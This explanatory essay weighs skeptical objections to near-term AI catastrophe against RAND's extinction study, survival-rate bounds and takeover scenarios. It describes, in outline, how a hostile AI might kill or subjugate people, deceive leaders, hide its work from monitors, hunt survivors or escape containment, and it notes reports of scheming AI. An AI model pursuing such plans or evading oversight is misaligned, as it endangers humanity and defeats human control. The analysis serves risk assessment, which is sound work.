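# Objections to near-term AI catastrophe: human resilience, AI's need for electricity and hardware, and the difficulty of a coordinated attack

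## What do people who dismiss near-term AI catastrophe deny?

Some researchers who build artificial intelligence warn that it could kill most or all people, possibly within a few years. Many others accept that AI is becoming very capable but find this implausible. They point out that humans are numerous and live almost everywhere, that AI depends on power plants, chips and human labor, and that somebody would notice preparations for a worldwide attack. Here, a skeptic is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe in the next several years is implausible, whatever they think of AI's other harms. A risk advocate argues that catastrophe is likely enough to need urgent action. "Near-term" means within about ten years of 2026.

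### The dispute of September 2026

The disagreement reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

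Critics suspected a sales pitch, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which fits that theory badly. The best-known skeptical reply came from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at the companies mean what they say, but doubted that they know much about the world beyond their technical work.

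*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that risk advocates underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines. Its main complaint is that they don't adequately explain how machines would kill everyone. Even if machines were trying to take over, were superintelligent (much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), and could not be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the death of every human being. Marcus does not expect machines to attempt a takeover anytime soon, and has never seen a risk advocate give this explanation with any sophistication. The best attempt Marcus knows is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Marcus finds weak on this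 point. This argument places the burden of proof on risk advocates, but a poor account of how extinction would happen is a stronger reason to distrust that account than to think no route exists.

The technology journalist Carl Franzen reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and so would not set out to exterminate it. If it did threaten people, he added, they would have many ways to fight back, including using other AIs. Franzen worries more about humans who use AI to hurt other humans.

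### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Coxon and Hubinger wrote about the death of everyone. Much of the argument that followed slid between that and other outcomes, which differ enormously.

Forecasting tournaments have made it common to define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that means at least 830 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasting studies also count a fall below 5,000 survivors. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that shape their future, which can happen without any deaths.

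Marcus shows how a person can consistently reject one of these and accept another. In 2023, according to SpaceWar, he described how people might use AI to wreck markets, the victims might blame Russia, and the conflict might escalate to nuclear war. Asked in effect whether that meant the end of the species, he answered, "Extinction? I don't know." A large nuclear war could well pass the 10% mark. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that within a month of telling Anderson Cooper's viewers not to worry, Marcus warned on television that AI will lead to deaths and that the industry cannot police itself.

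The same distinction applies to forecasts by people who worry about AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). This estimate is about whether a system capable of taking control could exist. Such a system might not overthrow the government, and citizens could survive if it did.

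Widely quoted estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI doomsday, are hard to compare. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several and noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10% to 20%, and also that anybody who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

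People confuse the dates in this debate as much as the outcomes. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030 but presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Marcus and MIRI can both be right if nobody builds it by 2030.

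Hubinger's estimate is also closer to Marcus's headline than their quarrel suggests. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so someone with that estimate should expect humanity to be alive then. Hubinger said more than 10%, though, and the risk may not be spread evenly. The practical disagreement is over whether the risk is really that large, since a few percent chance of everyone dying would be ample reason for alarm.

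### Three objections to a successful attack

*AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, gives one account of what Marcus asks for, which is how a hostile superintelligence could kill humans. In a passage quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons released in major cities, uses a chemical trigger to kill most of them within hours, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Skeptics find such a story incredible for three kinds of reasons.

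The resilience objection is that humans are too numerous, dispersed and adaptable to be wiped out. A disaster that killed 99% of them would leave about 83 million people spread across every inhabited continent, and they would react to what was happening.

The dependence objection is that AI cannot defeat humans because it needs electricity, hardware and the people who maintain them. Those workers could switch the AI off, but if it killed them, it would lose the people who repair the grid and make new chips.

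According to the coordination objection, nobody could prepare and carry out a sudden worldwide attack without being noticed and stopped. The attacker would need laboratories, materials and transport in many countries, and an early mistake in any one country could alert governments everywhere.

People who raise these objections can grant that a capable and hostile AI exists, but they deny that it could cause a catastrophe soon. A Lawfare review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book separates two open questions: how difficult alignment is, and how likely a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would be to overthrow humanity.

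The overall risk depends heavily on the second question, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 40% chance that it is then hostile, and a 50% chance that a hostile one kills everyone within those ten years. Multiplying these gives 10%, which is Hubinger's threshold. A skeptic who accepted the first two figures but put the last at 2% would arrive at 0.4%. The skeptic and someone who held the 10% estimate would agree about nearly everything concerning AI as a technology but disagree about supply chains, epidemics and war.

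Other doubters dispute the earlier figures. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects the first. He wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they may be impossible, and that enlarging today's language models will not produce them. He dismissed AI companies' hope that AI will improve itself as a "rhetorical crutch". Newport still called the companies reckless, citing an OpenAI experiment that summer in which AI agents attacked systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He predicted "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

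Franzen mainly rejects the second figure, the chance that AI would be hostile. But his larger worry, that people may train AI and send it on destructive missions, weakens this objection. An AI used that way would be dangerous without any ill will of its own, so we would still have to ask whether it could succeed.

People who don't follow the technical debate also raise that question. In the comments on Newport's essay, one reader complained that news stories never describe how AI would kill everyone, given that it has no physical presence. Another replied that it could hack the systems that deliver power, water and gas, after which shops would run out of food within weeks and most people would starve within months. The first reader's complaint is a form of the dependence objection. The second reader's answer is that people depend on machines too, but a blackout long enough to starve a country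 would also shut down its data centers.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by many governments, gives some reason for calm about present systems. According to Axios, it found that they cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. However, the report came out in February, so it describes models that developers have since surpassed. Its finding is also about current abilities, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future systems.

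AI forecasts changed sharply in November. METR, an independent evaluator, reported that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

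All the forecasters in the group now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their simple extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

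These forecasters have changed their minds before. In January 2026 they expected AI to code autonomously only in the early 2030s and set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). By April, after faster progress than the group had expected, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Such large changes within a year are a good reason not to rely on any particular date, and the November revision is based more on METR's report on a single company than on any other source. Mowshowitz (2026), who shares the group's alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in his commentary *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also distinguishes between the dates at which AI might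 take over research, pass the point where human decisions still matter, visibly take charge, and kill everyone.

The METR estimate counts against Newport's position, because an outside evaluator with access to internal data now thinks that AI is speeding up AI research, a process Newport had dismissed. The speed-up does not prove that this process will lead to superintelligence. The estimate barely affects the three objections about success, because both of the group's milestones describe work done on computers, and AI could reach them without robots, mines or power stations of its own.

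Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, drew a much more physical conclusion from the update. As Wennerberg quotes the post, Shlegeris saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as released bioweapons or major wars. The figure therefore covers a good deal besides extinction. (Five days later Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, attributed nearly the same sentence to Christiano. Wennerberg's earlier attribution is probably the right one, since it comes with a link to a reporter's reply to Shlegeris.)

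On November 24, Axios published a report about unreleased AI models. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Faisal (2026), summarizing the Axios story in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, wrote that the sources described internal systems that are difficult or sometimes impossible to contain or control, even during testing. Employees were debating whether to keep such models in-house, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger ones. The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the models. If the accounts are accurate, they weaken the case of any skeptic who relies on developers to confine a dangerous system, though a model that escaped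 its test environment would still need electricity.

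## Are humans too numerous and too widespread to be wiped out?

The resilience objection is clearest when it grants the attacker almost everything. In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, Archer (2026) supposes that an AI vastly smarter than people decides to kill all eight billion of them, gains control of every nuclear weapon on Earth, and launches them all. Archer cites a study in *Nature Food* that estimated a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would eventually kill more than five billion people, largely through famine. That would leave roughly three billion people alive on farms, islands and ships, in mountains and deserts, and in small towns far from any target.

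Archer complains that people let "superintelligent" come to mean "omnipotent". The nuclear example is a reply to the claim that AI will kill everyone, and it is much weaker against the claim that AI might kill 10% of humanity.

### The record of disasters

Nothing in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and the Second World War about 3%. In the Americas, epidemics that arrived with European colonists may have killed 90% of the indigenous population, yet tens of millions of indigenous people live there today.

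The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years, and some researchers have argued that humans barely survived it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reviewed the evidence in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* and doubted that humans came so close to extinction. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no population crash at the time. But those climate records average over decades, so a few terrible years followed by a quick recovery might not show up in them.

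Nidhi Kalra of RAND, a research organization known for its national security work, appealed to the same history in a panel discussion that The Debrief covered. "We are an incredibly resilient species, looking back over millions of years," Kalra said. Two RAND colleagues on the panel, Boudreaux and Alstott, disagreed that this made humanity's future safe from AI, and pointed out that extinction is not the only catastrophe to worry about.

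### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's long survival to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If that risk is the same every year, and we call it m, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−mT). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 14,000, mT would be about 14.3, and the chance of lasting this long would be exp(−14.3), or about 0.0000006, which is less than one in a million. So unless our ancestors were extremely lucky, the yearly risk must be lower than 1 in 14,000.

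We can set a tighter limit, but with less confidence. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years is 10%, which is too likely to rule out. If we count from two million years ago, when the genus *Homo* emerged, the same 10% standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000. The 10% is the chance that we would survive this long at that level of risk, not the chance that the risk is that high. Even the loosest limit, 1 in 14,000 per year, caps the risk of natural extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 1,400.

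An obvious worry about inferring safety from humanity's long survival is that nobody could make the inference if humans had died out. If thousands of intelligent species lived on separate planets, nearly all of them in great danger, the few that survived long enough to develop science would look back on a long unbroken record. They might conclude that they had always been safe, but any species that developed science would have such a record, however much danger it had faced.

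Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. They assumed that after a species appears, it must pass some further step, such as language, writing or science, before anyone can study its past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the one-in-a-million limit rises only from about 1 in 14,500 a year to about 1 in 12,000, however slow the rate. The rise is small because a species in great danger that does reach science usually reaches it early, before it can go extinct. For example, if extinction typically came within 1,000 years and science normally took a million, the few species that reached science would do so after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a record of about that length, far short of 200,000 years.

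The distortion can be severe if science needs a nearly fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, with no chance of arriving early. Every species that could ask the question would then have a long record of survival whatever the danger, so the record would be worthless as evidence. The paper rejects this possibility as implausible. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million by the paper's formula (its text gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts luck that improbable should also allow some tiny chance that science could have developed early. Archaeology also suggests that the timing could have varied, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

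Evidence from other species is less open to the worry, because their fates had little effect on whether humans would become scientists. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions of all sizes have occurred about once every 30 million years. Both figures are well within the limit.

The bound therefore holds up well, but it covers only natural hazards that have stayed constant or become less dangerous. Humans have survived eruptions and asteroid impacts for 200,000 years, but they have no comparable record with nuclear weapons, and the paper expressly offers no guarantee about dangers that people create. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds would make the risk of extinction that year 1 in 3,000,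 more than four times the limit for all natural causes together. The paper also lists artificial general intelligence among the future technologies that nobody should dismiss too quickly.

Humanity's long survival is therefore good evidence of human resilience, but it provides no evidence about what an AI attacker could do. The traits that got people through ice ages, such as a varied diet and the ability to live almost anywhere, would still help them, though it is unclear how much against an attacker that can plan.

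### From collapse to extinction

Most people alive today have never lived without shops, piped water or electricity, which might make them more fragile than their ancestors. In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a catastrophe that brought down civilization would therefore lead to extinction within about a generation.

Rodriguez considered three cases. In the mildest, half the population dies and the infrastructure stays intact. Rodriguez thought extinction exceedingly unlikely in this case, because several billion survivors could live on fresh water and the stock in shops and warehouses for one to ten years, and tens of millions could learn to feed themselves in that time. If 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, Rodriguez still considered extinction "very unlikely". If 99.99% died, leaving some 800,000 people with wrecked infrastructure and a disrupted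 climate, Rodriguez considered it "fairly unlikely".

Some historical cases count against this optimism. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition died in Australia, a much less harsh environment, because they knew too little about their surroundings. Stranded office workers might do no better, but Rodriguez points out that between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food, and that more than 50 million of them would very likely still have what they need to continue.

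Much of the optimism about the severe cases comes from the expectation that survivors would be scattered. Suppose 8 million people are left in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out depends on how many groups there are.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
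| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |

The high figures in the lower rows are little cause for alarm, because a group of a million people seems unlikely to face a 99% chance of leaving no survivors. Small groups might well face such odds, but there would be thousands of them.

Recovery doesn't need many people, either. Rodriguez puts the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last at 100 to 1,000, and notes that even this is a soft limit, since the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

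These judgments are tentative. Some parts of the research rest on only five to ten hours of reading and interviews, and Rodriguez calls the work a first step. The research also sets aside the possibility of a second catastrophe, and the table works only if each group's fate is almost independent of the others', which is true of a drought in one region but not of a deliberate campaign against survivors.

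### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is the most direct attempt to test the resilience objection. Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted both AI doom and the value of putting numbers on it. Their starting hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would refute, was that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat" because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed.

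They then tried to build one. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only complete human extinction. They looked at how AI might exploit three dangers that people already regard as threats to human existence: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

The RAND study found that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, it could not hit everyone directly. Fires in the most fuel-rich places on the planet would put up less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study on how AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI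 might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control without permission. The study's conclusion that none of these would cause extinction does not mean that none of them could start a war.

Vermeer's team found engineered disease harder to dismiss. They thought that a designer could probably make a pathogen almost 100% lethal and that an AI could arrange for it to spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them in some other way. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the team says it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

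The third possibility was deliberate warming with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. People could survive ordinary climate change by retreating as far as the poles, but according to Vermeer, a quantity of these gases smaller than the mass of plastic the world produces each year would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", while describing AI's part in it as unclear. An AI would have to run a chemical industry on that scale and hide its purpose from international monitors. The planet would also take time to heat up, so this is unlikely to cause extinction by 2030.

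From the three cases the team drew four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

The team judged that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. It would need the last because it would still have people to kill after society had started to collapse, and this requirement also raises the dependence objection. But Vermeer also wrote in Scientific American that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

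Skeptics can fairly cite the study's finding that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but the study does not prove that humans are too resilient to be wiped out. Of the three means the team examined, it rejected one, could not decide about another, and found that the third would work if somebody managed to carry it out. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the risk is highly uncertain. Vermeer instead favors cuts in nuclear arsenals, limits on the most potent warming gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

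### The last few hundred thousand people

Part of the difficulty that RAND kept running into is arithmetic. About 8.2 billion people were alive when the study came out, so a pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000. Some forecasting studies define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. To reach that threshold, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99994% of people, including more than 99% of the 820,000 whom the pathogen had failed to kill. Those 820,000 would mostly be people in remote places, people with unusual immunity, and people who had heeded warnings and isolated themselves.

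Risk advocates reply that killing everyone seems harder than it is because our intuitions come from accidental disasters, such as plagues, eruptions and famines, which are not directed at survivors. An epidemic dies out when too few people are left to infect, and an island it misses stays safe. An attacker trying to kill everyone could find out which islands it had missed and try again.

This reply weakens the argument that humans would survive because they live in many scattered groups. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single attacker is able to find and kill every group. The chance of extinction is then at least 10%, whether there are 80 groups or 8,000. Scattering protects people much better from unrelated disasters than from one attacker that can locate them all. A skeptic can answer that the attacker would need aircraft, fuel, sensors and repairs to hunt survivors, all after a collapse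 it had itself caused. The reply therefore depends on how well the AI could keep such equipment running.

The optimistic reading of the record also leaves out the several other kinds of human that once shared the planet with our species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction, and describe this as an early form of human-made extinction risk. Neanderthals had a long history of surviving natural hazards, including repeated ice ages, but this did not save them when modern humans, a more capable competitor, spread into their territory.

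The comparison with Neanderthals supports the risk advocate's claim that humans could be wiped out, but also the skeptic's doubt that it would happen soon. Neanderthals were few, and modern humans overlapped with them for thousands of years. Nobody needed a plan to exterminate them, and probably nobody had one. A similarly slow displacement would be a disaster for humanity in the long run, but Coxon warned of a disaster before 2031.

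An attacker could also combine several means. The RAND report, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, says that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centers followed. It adds that a small remnant would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, so extinction might follow even if a viable population survived the attack. These scenarios go beyond what Rodriguez examined, and they weaken any conclusion drawn from studying each threat separately.

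Combining methods of attack helps less if the same people tend to survive each one. If surviving one method had no bearing on surviving the next, three methods that each killed 99% of the people exposed to them would leave only 8,200 of 8.2 billion people alive, and a fourth would leave 82. In reality, surviving one would be strongly linked to surviving the others. A family on a remote island may escape a pandemic because few ships call there, and for much the same reason no warhead is aimed at the island. If 100,000 people live beyond the reach of every method, combining the methods will still leave them alive. A combined attack becomes much more dangerous when the attacker chooses later methods to suit the survivors of earlier ones, but this again requires it to look for them.

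### Extinction that nobody intends

All this assumes an attacker that sets out to kill the last survivors. Many people who warn about AI risk instead expect humans to die because a machine economy takes over the land, air and water they need.

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* concedes that humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, and that an AI might not bother with remote communities that posed no threat. But it argues that a superintelligence in uncontested control of the world could expand its industry exponentially. Unlike the harm from a bomb or a pandemic, this growth would not be limited by a blast radius or a shortage of people to infect. Factories and power plants might cover the Earth's surface and heat it until nothing could live there. Even people on a distant island would lose their habitat, as animals do when a forest is cleared. The argument assumes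 that the AI already controls the world and cares about nothing that includes human life. AISafety.info acknowledges that people might survive if the AI cared about them just a little.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over. The largest share of that, 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion, while an active wish to kill people contributes about 4 points. The estimate is not higher because sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive could be enough. The notes put the chance of at least a faint preference at perhaps 85%. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely than not, and no available evidence settles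 the disagreement.

The notes also count any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. This is a reasonable definition, but it means the 25% does not show what would happen in the first ten years.

Human extinction as a by-product of industrial growth could happen in the near term only if machines can multiply far faster than any economy has grown. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. By a rough calculation, eight doublings would bring this to about 5,000 trillion watts. If the energy came from nuclear reactions, the waste heat would warm the planet two to three times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide does. Eight doublings take eight years if machines can double the world's industry every year, and eighty if each doubling takes a decade.

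Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how humans might be wiped out without any takeover. They wrote the paper to answer skeptics who keep asking "But how?" It sorts every event in which all or almost all humans are killed into five kinds. In one, nobody intends to kill. In the other four, the killing is intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by an AI.

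In one story of unintended extinction, language models take over business correspondence by 2026 and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some countries grant robots legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, outcompete people at nearly everything, and become the main producers and consumers. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops. Food runs short, pollution that is harmless to machines spreads, and the people who protest have too little money and too few votes to change anything. Most of them starve within a few years after farming ends.

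This doesn't contradict RAND's finding that extinction would need an actor who was seeking it. That finding covers only the three scenarios RAND examined, and a machine economy that crowds out agriculture is not one of them. Critch and Tsimerman also tell a story about states in which nobody is trying to cause human extinction, though somebody does intend to kill an enemy. Governments program drone fleets with rigid rules for retaliation, each response triggers further retaliation by the other side, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

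A skeptic will find the dates implausible. In the story, robots make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities soon after 2027, or around 200,000 machines in a city of ten million. The politics are just as doubtful, because billions of people would have to let their food supply shrink while they still had governments, armies and physical access to the solar panels. The story is presented as a possibility, not a forecast. It shows that RAND's first requirement is not strictly necessary, but it gives little reason to expect extinction within ten years.

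### Methods that nobody has described

Critics of the RAND study also complained that it considered only three ways of wiping out humanity. They argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to dangers that human analysts had listed in advance, and that the RAND team was trying to predict the choices of something much smarter than themselves. Some added that an AI could take control without killing everyone, then take as long as it liked to kill the survivors.

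The history of technology supports this complaint. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues observe that a century ago the danger from nuclear weapons might have seemed extremely implausible. A team examining the three gravest threats to humanity in 1925 would almost certainly have left out the atomic bomb, however carefully it studied the three it chose.

Skeptics answer that an unspecified method cannot be tested. Whenever someone shows that a weapon would leave survivors, the risk advocate can say the AI would think of something better, so no finding could count against the claim. This is why Marcus asks for an account of how the killing would be done, and it is what Archer means by turning "superintelligent" into "omnipotent". Being smarter than every human does not give an AI unlimited energy or let it act everywhere at once.

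People who warn of AI catastrophe often reply with an analogy to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will lead to defeat. The analogy shows that it is possible to predict a result without knowing how it will come about. But the beginner's confidence comes from thousands of recorded games, and there are none between humanity and a superintelligence. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and two pawns can also lose to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces, so predicting the outcome requires knowing each side's resources as well as its skill.

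The complaint also weakens RAND's list of weapons more than its list of requirements. Whatever the method, an AI would have to act on the physical world, with or without human help, and complete the attack after the people who ran its power supply were dead or in hiding. RAND derived these requirements from three scenarios, but it is hard to think of a deliberate attack that would avoid them.

Unknown methods therefore deserve some weight, and more weight over longer periods. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. The first bombs followed in 1945, after a wartime program that employed more than 100,000 people and built enormous plants, and arsenals that could threaten whole continents took years more. A new method of killing people would also have to be developed and manufactured before use, and that could happen by 2030 only if AI sped up the physical work as well as the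 thinking.

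## Do the objections hold if a catastrophe leaves survivors?

Much of the resilience objection relies on the last few hundred thousand people, who would be by far the hardest to kill. But a disaster that killed 830 million people would count as a catastrophe even though about 7.5 billion would survive, and an AI might take permanent control of the world while killing far fewer. The main reply to the objection is therefore that it applies to extinction but has little bearing on the other two outcomes.

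The Black Death may have been a catastrophe of this size, killing 10% of humanity in about five years. No event since then has killed so large a share so quickly.

### The surrender after Rotterdam

In reply to RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about AI risk, argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everybody in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered. The dead were about 0.013% of the country's 9 million or so inhabitants. The same share of today's world population would be about 1.1 million people.

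This figure is much too low as an estimate of the deaths needed to conquer a country. By the time the bombs fell, Germany had been invading for four days, some 2,000 Dutch soldiers were dead or dying, and the government had left for London. The Dutch army was already losing when the bombing, and a threat to bomb Utrecht too, ended its resistance. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing in 1940 and 1941, about seven times as large a share of its population as the Dutch lost, and did not surrender. The Soviet Union lost over a tenth of its people and fought on. Whether a country surrenders depends much less on how many have died than on whether it can still resist.

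The Observatory is right about the general point, though. A conqueror has to break organized resistance, which usually takes far fewer deaths than extermination.

Surrendering to an AI would differ from surrendering to an army. One Dutch general could order the troops to stop fighting, whereas the world has nearly 200 governments and no common commander. Each government would have to believe both the AI's threat and that obeying would spare its people, since no one would have a reason to give in to an AI they thought meant to kill them anyway. But an AI might never ask for a surrender. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate opinion through the media, or steal money and hire people to do what it needs. If it worked through a government that people already obeyed, most of them would never have to decide whether to surrender.

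The Germans also had soldiers to hold the country, and most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs. An AI would need robots or human followers to hold a country. If it had them, it could overcome much of the objection that it depends on electricity and hardware, because a conquered population can keep running power stations and chip factories. Those workers would have some leverage because they could strike, as Dutch railway workers did against the occupation in September 1944. The Germans used their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. The effect of a strike against an AI would likewise depend on how easily the AI could replace the strikers.

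The occupation ended after five years because Allied armies came from outside, so Rotterdam is poor evidence for a permanent loss of control unless AI rule would last longer. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that it would. Foreign intervention and the aging and death of rulers have destabilized past regimes, but a world government run by AI would face neither. It could store exact copies of its goals in many places, restore an earlier version of any AI whose values had drifted, and watch people closely enough to stop anyone from building a rival. On this account, it could last for millions of years.

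The argument is about what is feasible, and it assumes that an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance and that somebody has learned how to give AI systems stable goals. It gives good reason to think that a worldwide takeover might be irreversible, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain the kind of dominance that the German army had outside Rotterdam.

### Losing control without an attack

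*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity might lose control without an attack, a conspiracy among AIs or a sudden jump in their abilities. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well but are not guaranteed to.

People keep these systems serving human interests partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also serve people because they cannot run without human participation. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the shopper has money because they are paid for their work too. Labor has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have had a reason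 to educate their people and keep them reasonably content.

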